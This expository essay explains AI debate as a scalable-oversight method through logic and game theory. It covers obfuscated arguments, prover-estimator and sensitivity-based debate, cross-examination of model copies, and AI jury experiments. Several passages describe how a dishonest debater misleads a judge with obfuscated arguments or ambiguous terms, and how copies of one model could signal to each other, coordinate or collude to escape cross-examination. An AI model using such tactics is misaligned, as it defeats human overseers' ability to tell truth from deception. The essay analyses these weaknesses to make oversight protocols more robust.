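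A group of judges may correct some of a single judge's mistakes. When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of several people by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3%. Individually, people who read a debate were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 74% when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A developer could therefore use only the confident verdicts, but this would leave many questions undecided.

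Discussion after the debate did not help the human judges, whose accuracy stayed at about 62%. For AI judges, its effect depended on the makeup of the group. Carro and colleagues told some judges to start with a true belief about the subject and others with a false one. In groups of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1% after discussion, a change that could be due to chance. In groups drawn from five different models, whose judges also had different personal profiles, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

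The copies tended to agree with the majority, especially when it was wrong. In the groups of seven copies, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In the mixed groups, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Carro and colleagues think the result for copies could challenge Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The evidence is indirect, because these judges were discussing a verdict and nobody rewarded them for exposing a mistake. The result more directly supports not filling a jury with copies of one model.

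## What if a winning strategy exists but no player can find it?

The logical definitions of truth and validity require only that a winning strategy exist, not that a player can find it. In an AI debate, the honest debater has to find the winning moves in the time available. Even a judge who never makes a mistake can't help a debater who has a winning strategy but doesn't know what it is.

### Games that a program can referee but not win

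Suppose player A is given a computer program, names a number, and wins if the program stops within that many steps. Anyone can check the result by running the program for that long. A has a winning strategy exactly when the program eventually stops, because A can then name a large enough number. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. So, as *Undecidable problems* (2012) points out, no program can tell, for every game of this kind, who can win, even though each game lasts only one move.

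Dialogues about sentences with "every" and "some" raise the same difficulty. Every play ends with a winner, but by Church and Turing's result, no program can determine for every thesis whether the proponent has a winning strategy. The difficulty comes from the choice of a repetition rank, the number of times a player may attack the same statement. Once both players have picked their ranks, plays have a maximum length. Names that have not come up yet are interchangeable, so only finitely many plays really differ, and a computer can work backwards through them to find which player has a winning strategy.

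A higher rank doesn't help the opponent, so a computer can give the opponent rank 1 and try ranks 1, 2, 3 and so on for the proponent. If the thesis is valid, the search eventually finds a rank that works and a winning strategy for it; otherwise, the search never ends. No program can calculate from the thesis how far the search needs to go, because that program could be used to decide validity.

A proponent with unlimited time can therefore find a winning strategy for any valid thesis. In 1957 the computer scientist Michael Rabin described a game in which even unlimited time would not help. It has three moves, which Suppes (1958) sets out in a review:

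1. Player I picks a number i.
2. Player II sees i and picks a number j.
3. Player I sees j and picks a number k. Player I wins if g(k) = i + j, and otherwise Player II wins.

Here g is a fixed function that a program can compute, so checking who won takes one evaluation of g and one addition. Let G be the set of values that g takes. Player II wins by choosing j so that i + j lies outside G, because then no k satisfies g(k) = i + j.

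Rabin chose g so that G is a *simple set*, a kind of set the logician Emil Post constructed in 1944. Infinitely many numbers lie outside a simple set, but no program can print an endless list of different numbers that all lie outside it. We can build one by numbering all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and running them side by side. The first time program e prints a number greater than 2e, that number goes into G. Only programs numbered below n can add a number up to 2n to G, so more than half of the numbers up to 2n stay outside G. But a program that prints an endless list of different numbers must eventually print one greater than 2e, so at least one number on its list is in G.

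Player II always has a winning answer, since some number larger than i lies outside G. Suppose a program could calculate a winning j for every i. Someone could run it for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and print i + j each time. This would produce an endless list of numbers outside G, which is impossible. So Player II has a winning strategy, but no program can follow one.

Suppes also reports Rabin's result about repeated play. If Player II uses the same program every time, Player I can learn to beat it. Player I tries different opening numbers, notes the answers, and meanwhile computes g(1), g(2), g(3) and so on. At least one of the sums i + j is in G, so it eventually turns up among these values. Player I then opens with the same i, gets the same j, and wins.

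A program that plays as Player I can also lose. It always opens with the same number, and Player II's program can include a winning answer to that number. So if both players must be programs, every program loses to some other program, as every choice does in rock-paper-scissors, and the game is no longer determined.

A device that could look up which programs stop would be enough to win Rabin's game, because i + j is outside G exactly when the search for a matching k never stops. Some infinite games require much more powerful devices. These devices can be arranged in levels, with each able to look up facts about the ones below it. Blass (1972) found that no fixed level is enough for all infinite games whose rules a program can apply.

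### Letting only machines play

Hintikka proposed counting only *computable* strategies, those that a program can follow. This changes which sentences are true. An example is "every program either stops or never stops". In the semantic game for this sentence, the falsifier picks a program and the verifier picks "stops" or "never stops". A verifier who picks "stops" must name a number of steps after which the program has stopped. A verifier who picks "never stops" loses if the falsifier can name such a number.

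The sentence is true by Tarski's definition. But the verifier has no computable winning strategy, because such a strategy would have to determine which programs stop, so the sentence is not true under Hintikka's proposal. Its negation is not true either, because whichever program the falsifier picks, one of the verifier's two choices wins. The proposal thus makes truth more useful to a player, but some games are no longer determined, and truth no longer always agrees with Tarski's definition.

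Even if a winning strategy is computable, there is no guarantee that anyone can find it. In the one-move game, "name 4,017" is a computable strategy, and it may win even if nobody knows that it does.

In 2003 Giorgi Japaridze introduced computability logic, in which sentences stand for tasks instead of statements that are true or false. A machine plays against its environment, which could be a person using it. The machine can perform the task if it wins whatever the environment does. Negation swaps the roles, as in Hintikka's game, but there is more than one kind of "or":

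- With the *choice* "or", the machine must pick one of two games and win it. No machine can do this for "this program stops or it never stops" when the environment may supply any program.
- With the *parallel* "or", the machine plays both games and needs to win only one. It can always win "A or not A" by copying the environment's moves from one game to the other, as the novice did with the two grandmasters.

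Computability logic accepts "A or not A" for one meaning of "or" and rejects it for the other. A sentence is valid if it stands for a task that a machine can perform whatever the parts of the sentence mean. But a machine that needs a trillion years still counts as performing the task, so the logic is a poor guide to what a debater can do.

AI debates avoid the problem in Rabin's game because the number and length of statements are limited. A program could in principle find a winning strategy by working backwards from every possible ending, but this would take far too long.

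### A flaw that neither debater can locate

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about physics questions, judged by other people. The researchers had improved the rules to stop dishonest debaters from evading questions or exploiting ambiguous words, but they found a problem they could not fix. A dishonest debater could often win support for a false answer with an *obfuscated argument*. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, but neither knows which of its many steps is wrong.

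Suppose Alice defends a false answer with an argument of 1,000 steps, all of which need to be right, and exactly one is wrong. Bob has solved the problem in another way, so he knows there is a mistake, but as far as he can tell, each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If the judge checks ten steps, the chance of finding the mistake is 1%.

Now suppose Alice's argument is correct and a dishonest Bob says the same thing. The judge checks ten steps and finds no mistake, which would happen 99% of the time even if the argument contained one. A judge who started at 50% should now give Alice's argument a 50.3% chance of being correct.

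Splitting the argument in half doesn't help either. In the debate about the number of primes, Bob had to know which of Alice's two figures was false. If he has to guess at every split which half contains the mistake, he will find it among the 1,000 steps in about one debate in 1,000.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number so large that no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Quick tests show that it is not prime, without revealing a factor. A dishonest debater who claims that it has no factors can pick some number X and argue that there are none below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't always tell which, since repeating the split would then lead to a factor. The dishonest debater can likewise complain that the proof behind the quick test contains a mistake somewhere.

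Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to succeed. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that someone would have found any mistake in the proof, whereas nobody can be expected to find a factor. But they saw no such difference between honest and dishonest arguments about physics. In two honest arguments they mapped out, the biggest disagreement over any single step was whether it was almost certain or only 96% likely to be right. Judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

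They also describe how a dishonest debater can construct an obfuscated argument. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, then supports that claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has made enough false assumptions for the false answer to follow.

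The evidence consists of worked examples from debates between people. Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had studied, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The examples count against the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because Bob may know that Alice is wrong but be unable to show it. Pudlák's questioner was in a similar position, for lack of memory rather than time.

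Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust a debate only if random checks would expose a bad argument. This is possible if the argument is short enough to check thoroughly, or if its conclusion can be false only when many steps are wrong. Debaters limited to polynomial time could then solve only problems in the complexity class MA, whose solutions a randomised check can verify in polynomial time, and not all problems in PSPACE.

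### Writing out the whole argument

A debate *protocol* specifies what each debater may say, what the judge checks and how the debaters earn rewards. Suppose Alice answers "yes" to a question and Bob answers "no". Two properties link winning to the truth:

- *Completeness*: if the correct answer is "yes", an honest Alice wins with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
- *Soundness*: if the correct answer is "no", an honest Bob keeps Alice's probability of winning to at most s, whatever she does.

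Here c is greater than 1/2 and s is less than 1/2. When c = 1 and s = 0, these conditions match those of Hintikka's game, where the verifier has a winning strategy if the sentence is true and the falsifier has one if it is false.

In *doubly-efficient debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, the honest debater must be able to win in polynomial time, even if the liar has unlimited time, and the judge must do far less work than either. Alice writes out every step of her argument in a form that people can check. Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. In the example with 1,000 steps, Bob can check them all with about as much work as it took to write them out. If human judgement always gives the same correct answer to the same question, the honest debater always wins.

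A liar can't use the trick with RSA-2048 here, because writing out in full the claim that the number has no factors would take a step for every possible factor, more steps than any debater could write.

People don't always give the same answer, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed a version in which Alice states how likely a person is to agree with each step. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and says there is a 75% chance a human rater would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge polls human raters and compares their answers with her figure. The honest debater has at least a 60% chance of winning this version. Taking the majority result of 101 independent debates would raise this to about 98%.

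This version works well only if small changes in people's answers have a small effect on the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this effect with a number K. If no answer's probability changes by more than some small amount, the conclusion's probability changes by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgements the protocol needs grows with K². Suppose a conclusion holds only if 1,000 judgements are all "yes". If the chance of a "yes" falls from 100% to 99.9% for each judgement, the chance that all are "yes" falls to 37%. K is therefore at least 630, and the protocol would need more human judgements than checking every step once would.

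The main drawback is that somebody has to write out the whole argument. An AI programmer would need to explain every piece of a large program in advance, even though Bob might only want to question one function. The proofs also assume that debaters can predict human judgement accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether the method could be made to work if people are wrong about some questions.

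### Putting odds on each step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to arguments that the debaters spell out only where they disagree. Bob now only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be right, rather than find the mistake.

1. Alice says whether a claim is true, and Bob estimates the probability that it is.
2. Alice splits the claim into a few subclaims. Bob gives probabilities for them, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
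3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
4. The debaters split this subclaim in the same way, and continue until they reach a claim that a human judge can decide.

If Alice says one of Bob's probabilities is too low, her score is the result minus Bob's figure. If she says it is too high, the sign is reversed. In the last round, the result is the judge's verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false. In earlier rounds, it comes from Bob's next set of probabilities. For example, if Bob calls a claim 20% likely and then gives its parts probabilities that make it 70% likely, Alice can gain 0.5 on average if she said 20% was too low. Later rounds count for more, so an honest Alice who eventually exposes a wrong estimate makes up for earlier losses. She also gets a small reward if her answer agrees with Bob's opening estimate.

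Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims that all need to be true. One is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the whole claim 0%. If Alice picks a subclaim and calls 90% too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so she gains nothing on average and her obfuscated argument no longer works.

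A dishonest Bob could give the same figures for ten subclaims that are all true. If Alice knows they are true, she can call 90% too low and gain 0.1. But with 1,000 subclaims, Bob could spread his doubt across them by giving each one 99.9%, and she would gain only 0.001. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest Alice to use a *stable* argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most some small probability p of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρp of being wrong.

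| Argument | Fewest mistakes that would overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| a majority of 90 papers support a claim, and 60 of them do | 15 | 4 |
| a majority of 99 papers support a claim, and 50 of them do | 1 | 50 |
| all of 1,000 steps are right | 1 | 1,000 |

To deny the claim about 90 papers, Bob has to say that at least 15 of the 60 supporting papers are wrong. He must then give at least one of the 60 a probability of 75% or less of being right, and if Alice knows that this paper is right, she can gain at least 0.25.

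Completeness here means that an honest Alice with a stable argument, who can answer every subclaim correctly, can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob, where d is the number of rounds of splitting. Soundness means that for every Alice there is a Bob who limits her average reward to this minimum times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. If her argument is not stable, she may lose even when she is right, because the protocol can't distinguish her argument from an obfuscated one.

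The soundness guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so the result on any particular one may be wrong. It also limits how many subclaims Alice can use at a time, because with q subclaims the bound on Bob's work grows by a factor of about 2^(3q). That factor is 512 for three subclaims and over a billion for ten, so Alice would have to split the 90 papers over several rounds.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove only that a suitable Bob exists. Their proof starts with a Bob who gives every combination of answers the same probability, and corrects him whenever Alice could tell his probabilities from the truth. A limited number of corrections is enough, so the resulting Bob is not much larger than Alice. But each correction requires the true answers, which would take an exponential amount of computing to obtain, so they say the procedure "cannot be run." In the logical definitions,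 too, a strategy could exist without a way to find it, though here the strategy is at least small enough to use. Training would have to find Bob's strategy by other means, and could fail if it never explores the right moves.

The first version of the proof contained an error involving conditional probabilities in its definition of stability. Three other researchers found and corrected the error, and became co-authors of the July 2026 version.

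### Attacking a step at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* introduces *fractional block sensitivity debate*, which uses the same kind of stable argument but gives Bob a simpler task. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob either shows that her argument depends too much on individual subclaims, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round. A human judges the last subclaim.

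In the example with 90 papers, Bob randomly picks one of the 60 that Alice says support the claim. If the claim is false, at least 15 of those 60 don't support it, so he has at least a 1/4 chance of picking one of them, even if he knows nothing about the papers.

For other arguments, some subclaims matter more than others. Bob gives each subclaim a weight, keeping the total as small as possible while ensuring that any set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion has a combined weight of at least 1. This smallest total is the *fractional block sensitivity* of the argument, and it equals the ρ of the stability condition. Bob then picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight.

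Each of the 60 papers gets a weight of 1/15, because it takes 15 reversed answers to change the conclusion, and the weights add up to 4. If Alice's conclusion is false, reversing her false answers would change it, so those answers have a total weight of at least 1. Bob therefore picks one of them at least a quarter of the time.

If the debaters split claims d times, Bob reaches a false statement at the end with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three splits, this is at least 1/64. A liar would then lose at least one of 300 debates with over 99% probability, while checking every final statement could mean checking 90³ = 729,000 statements. An honest Alice wins every debate if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument stays within the limit on ρ.

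Bob's method works on every question, not just on average, and against every Alice. It is a *dominant* strategy, meaning it is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the opponent does. Honesty is also dominant for Alice. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, "for every Alice there is a Bob" who can counter her, but he may fail against a different Alice. Game theorists call this kind of outcome a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other gives the best reply.

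If Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, he has to learn a new one during training whenever she changes. This problem is unavoidable for programs playing Rabin's game, since each of them loses to some other program. If Bob has a dominant strategy, he can keep using it however Alice changes. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* therefore predicts that training will be more stable when a dominant strategy exists, but reports no training experiments.

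The proof assumes that the judge is always right about the final statement. If the judge were wrong 1% of the time, an honest Alice would have about a 95% chance of losing at least one of 300 debates, so a single loss would no longer show that she had lied. One could compare how often debaters lose instead, but a liar at the 1/64 limit would lose only about 2.5% of debates, compared with 1% for an honest Alice, and telling these rates apart reliably would take many more debates.

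The paper also proves that no protocol can do much better for the same arguments. If every split in an argument has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ and no two of its final questions are the same, the number of final statements that Bob and the judge together must check grows in proportion to ρ^d, where d is the number of successive splits. This holds even if Bob is honest. With ρ = 4, three successive splits and at most a 10% chance of error, they must check at least 52 statements. For an argument that is right only if all 1,000 of its steps are right, they must check at least 800.

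This limit holds when Bob and the judge can learn about human judgement only by asking for verdicts. For mathematical problems, interactive proofs do better by using the details of the computation they check, but nobody knows how to do the same with a person's judgement. The paper also leaves open whether Bob could do better by using his own ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

Nobody has shown how many important questions have stable arguments. An argument based on many independent studies is often stable, but a mathematical proof usually isn't, because one wrong step can ruin it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and debate only the rest. This would help if the steps that must be exactly right are ones that people can write in Lean. It may not help with a legal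 contract, because one misplaced comma can change the contract's effect, but deciding what it means still takes human judgement.

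## What changes when players cannot see every move?

In Hintikka's semantic game, both players know every earlier move, which is part of the reason one of them always has a winning strategy. In 1989 Hintikka and Gabriel Sandu introduced *independence-friendly logic*, in which a sentence can require a player to choose without knowing some of the earlier moves. Some versions of AI debate also hide moves, often deliberately, because a dishonest debater has more trouble avoiding an attack when it can't tell where the attack will come from.

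### Choosing without knowing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Independence Friendly Logic* (2009) explains that mathematicians had long used such restrictions. In the definition of continuity, the distance δ may depend on both the tolerance ε and the point a, but for *uniform* continuity it may depend only on ε. Doubling is uniformly continuous because δ = ε/2 works at every point. Squaring is continuous but not uniformly continuous. If ε is 1, any δ the verifier chooses fails at the point a = 1/δ, where a step of δ/2 changes the square by more than 1.

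Ordinary logic can express uniform continuity by putting "there is a δ" before "for every a". But reordering doesn't always help:

for every x there is a y, and for every z there is a w, chosen without knowing x, such that R(x, y, z, w).

Here the verifier needs a function f that gives y from x and a function g that gives w from z alone. In any ordinary ordering of the quantifiers, either w may depend on x or y may depend on z. Henkin had already proposed such patterns, called branching quantifiers, and Andrzej Ehrenfeucht showed that they can express that the domain is infinite, which no single first-order sentence can do.

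In a game for one sentence of independence-friendly logic, the verifier first names an object t. The falsifier picks x and the verifier answers with z. Then the falsifier picks y and the verifier answers with v, without knowing x. The verifier wins if z is not t, and if z and v are equal exactly when x and y are. Since the falsifier may pick the same object twice, the verifier can be sure of winning only by using the same function for both answers. This function must send different objects to different objects and never to t. On the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, "add one" does this with t = 1. No function does this on a domain of n objects, because it would need n different answers and only n − 1 objects are available.

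### A game that neither player can be sure to win

In the game for the sentence "for every x there is a y, chosen without knowing x, with x = y", played on the objects 0 and 1, the falsifier picks an object for x and the verifier picks one for y without seeing the falsifier's choice. The verifier wins if they match. Each player's only strategies are to pick 0 or to pick 1, and each strategy loses to one of the opponent's. Neither player has a winning strategy, so the sentence is neither true nor false, and logicians call it *undetermined*.

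Working backwards from the end of the game fails here. The verifier has a winning move after the falsifier picks 0 and a different one after the falsifier picks 1, so the method would mark both positions as wins for the verifier. But the verifier can't tell the two positions apart, so it can't know which move to make.

Whether a sentence is undetermined depends on the structure. The sentence "For every x there is a y, chosen without knowing x, with x less than or equal to y" is true in a structure with only one object, because the verifier can only pick that object. It is also true on 1, 2 and 3, because the verifier wins by always picking 3, but it is undetermined on all the natural numbers. *Changing a semantics* (2014) notes that restricting the available strategies, for example to model real players, can also make a determined game undetermined. Hintikka's proposal to count only computable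 strategies had that effect.

### A value between true and false

In the game on 0 and 1, a verifier who tosses a coin wins half the time, whatever the falsifier does. If the falsifier tosses a coin, the verifier can't win more often than that. With n objects, the same reasoning gives a winning probability of 1/n. *Linear Programming Tools for Analyzing Strategic Games of Independence-Friendly Logic and Applications* (Sevenster, 2014) describes a proposal to make this probability the *value* of the sentence, which grew out of an observation by Miklós Ajtai.

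A player may use a *mixed strategy*, which means choosing a complete strategy at random before play begins. Two mixed strategies are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own. The value of the game is the verifier's chance of winning in equilibrium. Von Neumann proved that every game with finitely many strategies has exactly one value. On a finite structure, true sentences have value 1, false sentences have value 0, and undetermined sentences have values strictly between 0 and 1.

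On infinite structures, a game may have no value. In the game about "less than or equal to" on all the numbers, the falsifier can answer any mixed strategy of the verifier's with a number so large that the verifier almost never reaches it. The verifier can answer any mixed strategy of the falsifier's in the same way.

It is also unclear what we can learn about a structure from a sentence's value. If we replace "x = y" with "x is not y" in the simple sentence, its value on a thousand objects is 0.999, but the sentence is still not true. Sevenster acknowledges that nobody has given a coherent interpretation of the number. Players are supposed to be trying to show that a sentence is true or false, but the sentence with "x = y" is true only in structures with one object and is never false. On two objects, then, both players would be trying to show something impossible. A value measures how well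 the verifier can do, which is useful for studying games but doesn't yet amount to a degree of truth.

### When "not" no longer means "not true"

With perfect information, swapping the players' roles made "not A" true exactly when A was not true. This no longer holds if A is the sentence about 0 and 1. After the swap, the original verifier picks first and wins if the two numbers differ, and again neither player has a winning strategy. So neither A nor "not A" is true. "A or not A" isn't true either, because the verifier can't be sure of winning whichever half it chooses.

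"Not A" in this sense means that the falsifier can refute A, which is stronger than saying that the verifier can't establish it. *Independence-friendly cylindric set algebras* (2007) describes each sentence as equivalent to a pair of statements, in effect that the verifier has winning functions and that the falsifier does. At most one of these statements can be true, and sometimes neither is.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hintikka replied that swapping roles had always been the right meaning of "not" and needed no justification. This position is consistent, but it gives up the argument that had connected his "not" with Tarski's. Hintikka also introduced a second negation, which makes "not A" true whenever A is not true. No move in the game corresponds to this negation, because it is a claim about the whole game, namely that the verifier has no winning strategy.

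### Passing information to oneself

An extra choice that looks irrelevant can undo the hiding:

for every x there is a z, and there is a y, chosen without knowing x, with x = y.

The condition "x = y" doesn't mention z, but the verifier can see x when picking z, and z when picking y. The verifier can therefore always win by setting z equal to x and then y equal to z, which is called *signalling*. Von Neumann and Morgenstern illustrated it with bridge, where two partners count as a single player and use their public moves to tell each other about their cards.

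Hodges used this sentence in 1997 to show that the rules must specify what a player may look at. In Hintikka's version, a strategy depends only on the other player's moves, so z doesn't help and the sentence stays undetermined on 0 and 1. In Hodges's version, players may also use their own earlier moves unless the sentence hides them. The two versions give the same results under perfect information, because players can work out their own earlier moves from their strategies.

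A player can sometimes match a hidden move without a signal. Consider the sentence "there is an x, and there is a y, chosen without knowing x, with x = y". The verifier, who chooses both values, can win by always picking 0, even if she forgets the first choice before making the second. Hiding a move limits what a choice can depend on, but the player still has a single strategy for all her choices. Copies of one AI system can coordinate in the same way without communicating.

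### Hidden moves in AI debate

In Kovařík and Carey's model, the debaters state their answers at the same time, so each answer is a hidden move. *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues' account of research at OpenAI in late 2019, describes rules that hide more moves. The researchers worried that speaking first or last might give a debater an advantage, and that a dishonest debater who set the terms of the discussion could keep the honest one busy criticising those terms. So they had both debaters write their arguments simultaneously, and then their objections. Under such rules, there may be no strategy that guarantees either debater a win, even with a perfect judge, so the most one can ask is that the honest debater wins much more often than not.

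Dishonest debaters also exploited ambiguous words. In one debate, an iceberg with a large air bubble floats in a tub. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't show that the water spills. If it means the ice and the air, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The dishonest debater waits to see which step the other debater attacks, then chooses the meaning that makes that step true.

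We can describe this as the game in which each player picks 0 or 1. The challenger picks x, the step to attack, and the liar picks y, the meaning. We number the options so that the liar survives when x and y match. A liar who sees x before picking y always survives, by picking the same number.

*Cross-examination* reverses the order. Barnes and colleagues let the honest debater question a copy of the liar made just after the liar wrote the argument, so the copy hasn't seen the later debate. The honest debater asks the copy which meaning it intended, then attacks the step that fails under that meaning. Answering at random doesn't help the liar much, because the honest debater can question perhaps ten copies and choose which answers to show the judge. Two different answers expose the lie, and if each copy chose between two meanings by coin toss, all ten would agree only once in 512 times.

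Nobody can copy a person, so Barnes and colleagues also designed a version for teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room before the debate. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his story, Bob's partner answers the same question after seeing only the earlier part of the debate. Alice's partner then sees the whole debate and both answers, and Alice's team wins if her partner can tell which answer is whose. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version. They reported that cross-examination in general seemed promising in several practical examples, but those examples did not measure its effect.

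### From PSPACE to NEXP

Barnes and colleagues claim that, in the idealised model of debate, cross-examination extends what a polynomial-time judge can settle from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, so the solutions may be exponentially long. It contains PSPACE, and most computer scientists expect it to be larger. Their argument concerns a computation whose states are too big to describe in a debate. The questioner asks copies of the lying debater about single bits of these states and uses the answers to find a wrong step.

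A colouring problem gives a simpler way to check the claim. Suppose a short program describes a network of 2¹⁰⁰ points by specifying which points are joined. Alice says that the points can be coloured with three colours so that joined points always differ. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing NEXP-complete problems to DQBF*, list this problem as NEXP-complete, which places it among the hardest in NEXP. Nobody could write out the colouring, but Bob can ask two copies of Alice for the colour of one point each. The judge checks that the colours agree if the points are the same and differ if the points are joined.

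If Alice is right and fixed a colouring before anyone copied her, her copies pass every test. If no colouring exists, the colour her copies name most often must be the same for at least two joined points. Each copy asked about either point names that colour at least a third of the time, so if Bob asks ten copies about each, he has at least a 96% chance of hearing it at least once for both points. He shows the judge those two answers and wins. Since every problem in NEXP translates into one of this kind, the claim holds for ideal debaters.

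The corresponding problem in logic concerns formulas that list, for each "there is" variable, the "for every" variables it may depend on. *Dependency Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability* (2019) traces these formulas to a 1979 paper by Peterson and Reif, and credits them and Azhar with proving in 2001 that deciding whether such a formula is true is NEXP-complete. *Solving Dependency Quantified Boolean Formulas Using Quantifier Localization* (2019) describes the formulas as games between one attacker and several defenders, each of whom sees only some of the attacker's moves. The colouring problem becomes a formula of this kind: for all points p and q, there is a colour chosen knowing only p, and a colour chosen knowing only q, such that the two colours pass the judge's checks. The two defenders who choose these colours play the same role as Alice's two copies.

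Hidden dependencies make the problem harder because a computer can no longer examine the branches one by one and forget each result. A point p must have the same colour in every branch where it appears, so the obvious method needs a table with an entry for every point. *Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (2026) uses these formulas to show a similar increase in difficulty, from PSPACE-complete to NEXP-hard, for certain games with chance and several goals.

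The analogy is imperfect because the definition of a strategy limits what the formula's defenders can see, whereas developers have to isolate Alice's copies in a debate. The formula is true only if the defenders can win every play, but Alice's copies may answer at random, so Bob can make exposing her likely but not certain. The argument about colouring also assumes that Alice can find a colouring if there is one and that Bob can find the flaw if there is none. Barnes and colleagues warned that real debaters can't do this when arguments are too large for them, which is known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

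### Copies that signal and debaters with secrets

If Alice's copies can hear each other's questions, cross-examination stops working. Suppose Alice falsely claims that two colours are enough to colour the corners of a triangle so that no two match. There are nine ways to ask two separate copies about one corner each, and whatever colours she has fixed, at least two of the nine expose her. Copies that know both questions are never caught, because they can name the same colour if the corners are the same and different colours otherwise, without having any colouring in mind.

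Bob's question may also reveal his plan. If he only asks whether "the iceberg" includes the air when he plans to attack the first step, the copy can guess his plan and adapt its answer. He can prevent this by asking the same question whatever he plans to do.

Keeping the copies apart causes another difficulty. Barnes and colleagues note that cross-examination rewards a debater for being unpredictable to its opponent while agreeing with its own copies. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. All four players are copies of each other, and a team loses if its members choose different moves. A team that always plays rock will lose to one that expects rock, but members who choose independently at random will match only a third of the time. A team could play a mixed strategy if its members shared a secret coin toss, but they have no way to share one. Barnes and colleagues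 think that such games have no equilibrium, so training might never settle. An honest debater with a consistent account has less need to be unpredictable, but that doesn't guarantee that training will produce honest debaters.

Private knowledge weakens cross-examination in a different way. Bob could find the two badly coloured points only because he knew how Alice's copies tend to answer. Barnes and colleagues assume he has this knowledge because the debaters are copies of each other and each knows everything the other knows. If Alice kept her colouring secret and it had a single flaw, Bob would have to find the flaw among 2¹⁰⁰ points by guessing. In another of their versions for people, the debaters talk openly with each other, and if an answer surprises the questioner, they go back to the round the answer concerns and continue from there.

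A secret fact is harder to deal with than a secret plan. If only Alice has seen a laboratory result, all her copies can report the same false number, and Bob has no contradiction to show the judge. Training both debaters from one system reduces such differences in knowledge, unless one of them receives documents that the other doesn't. Shared training also makes collusion easier.
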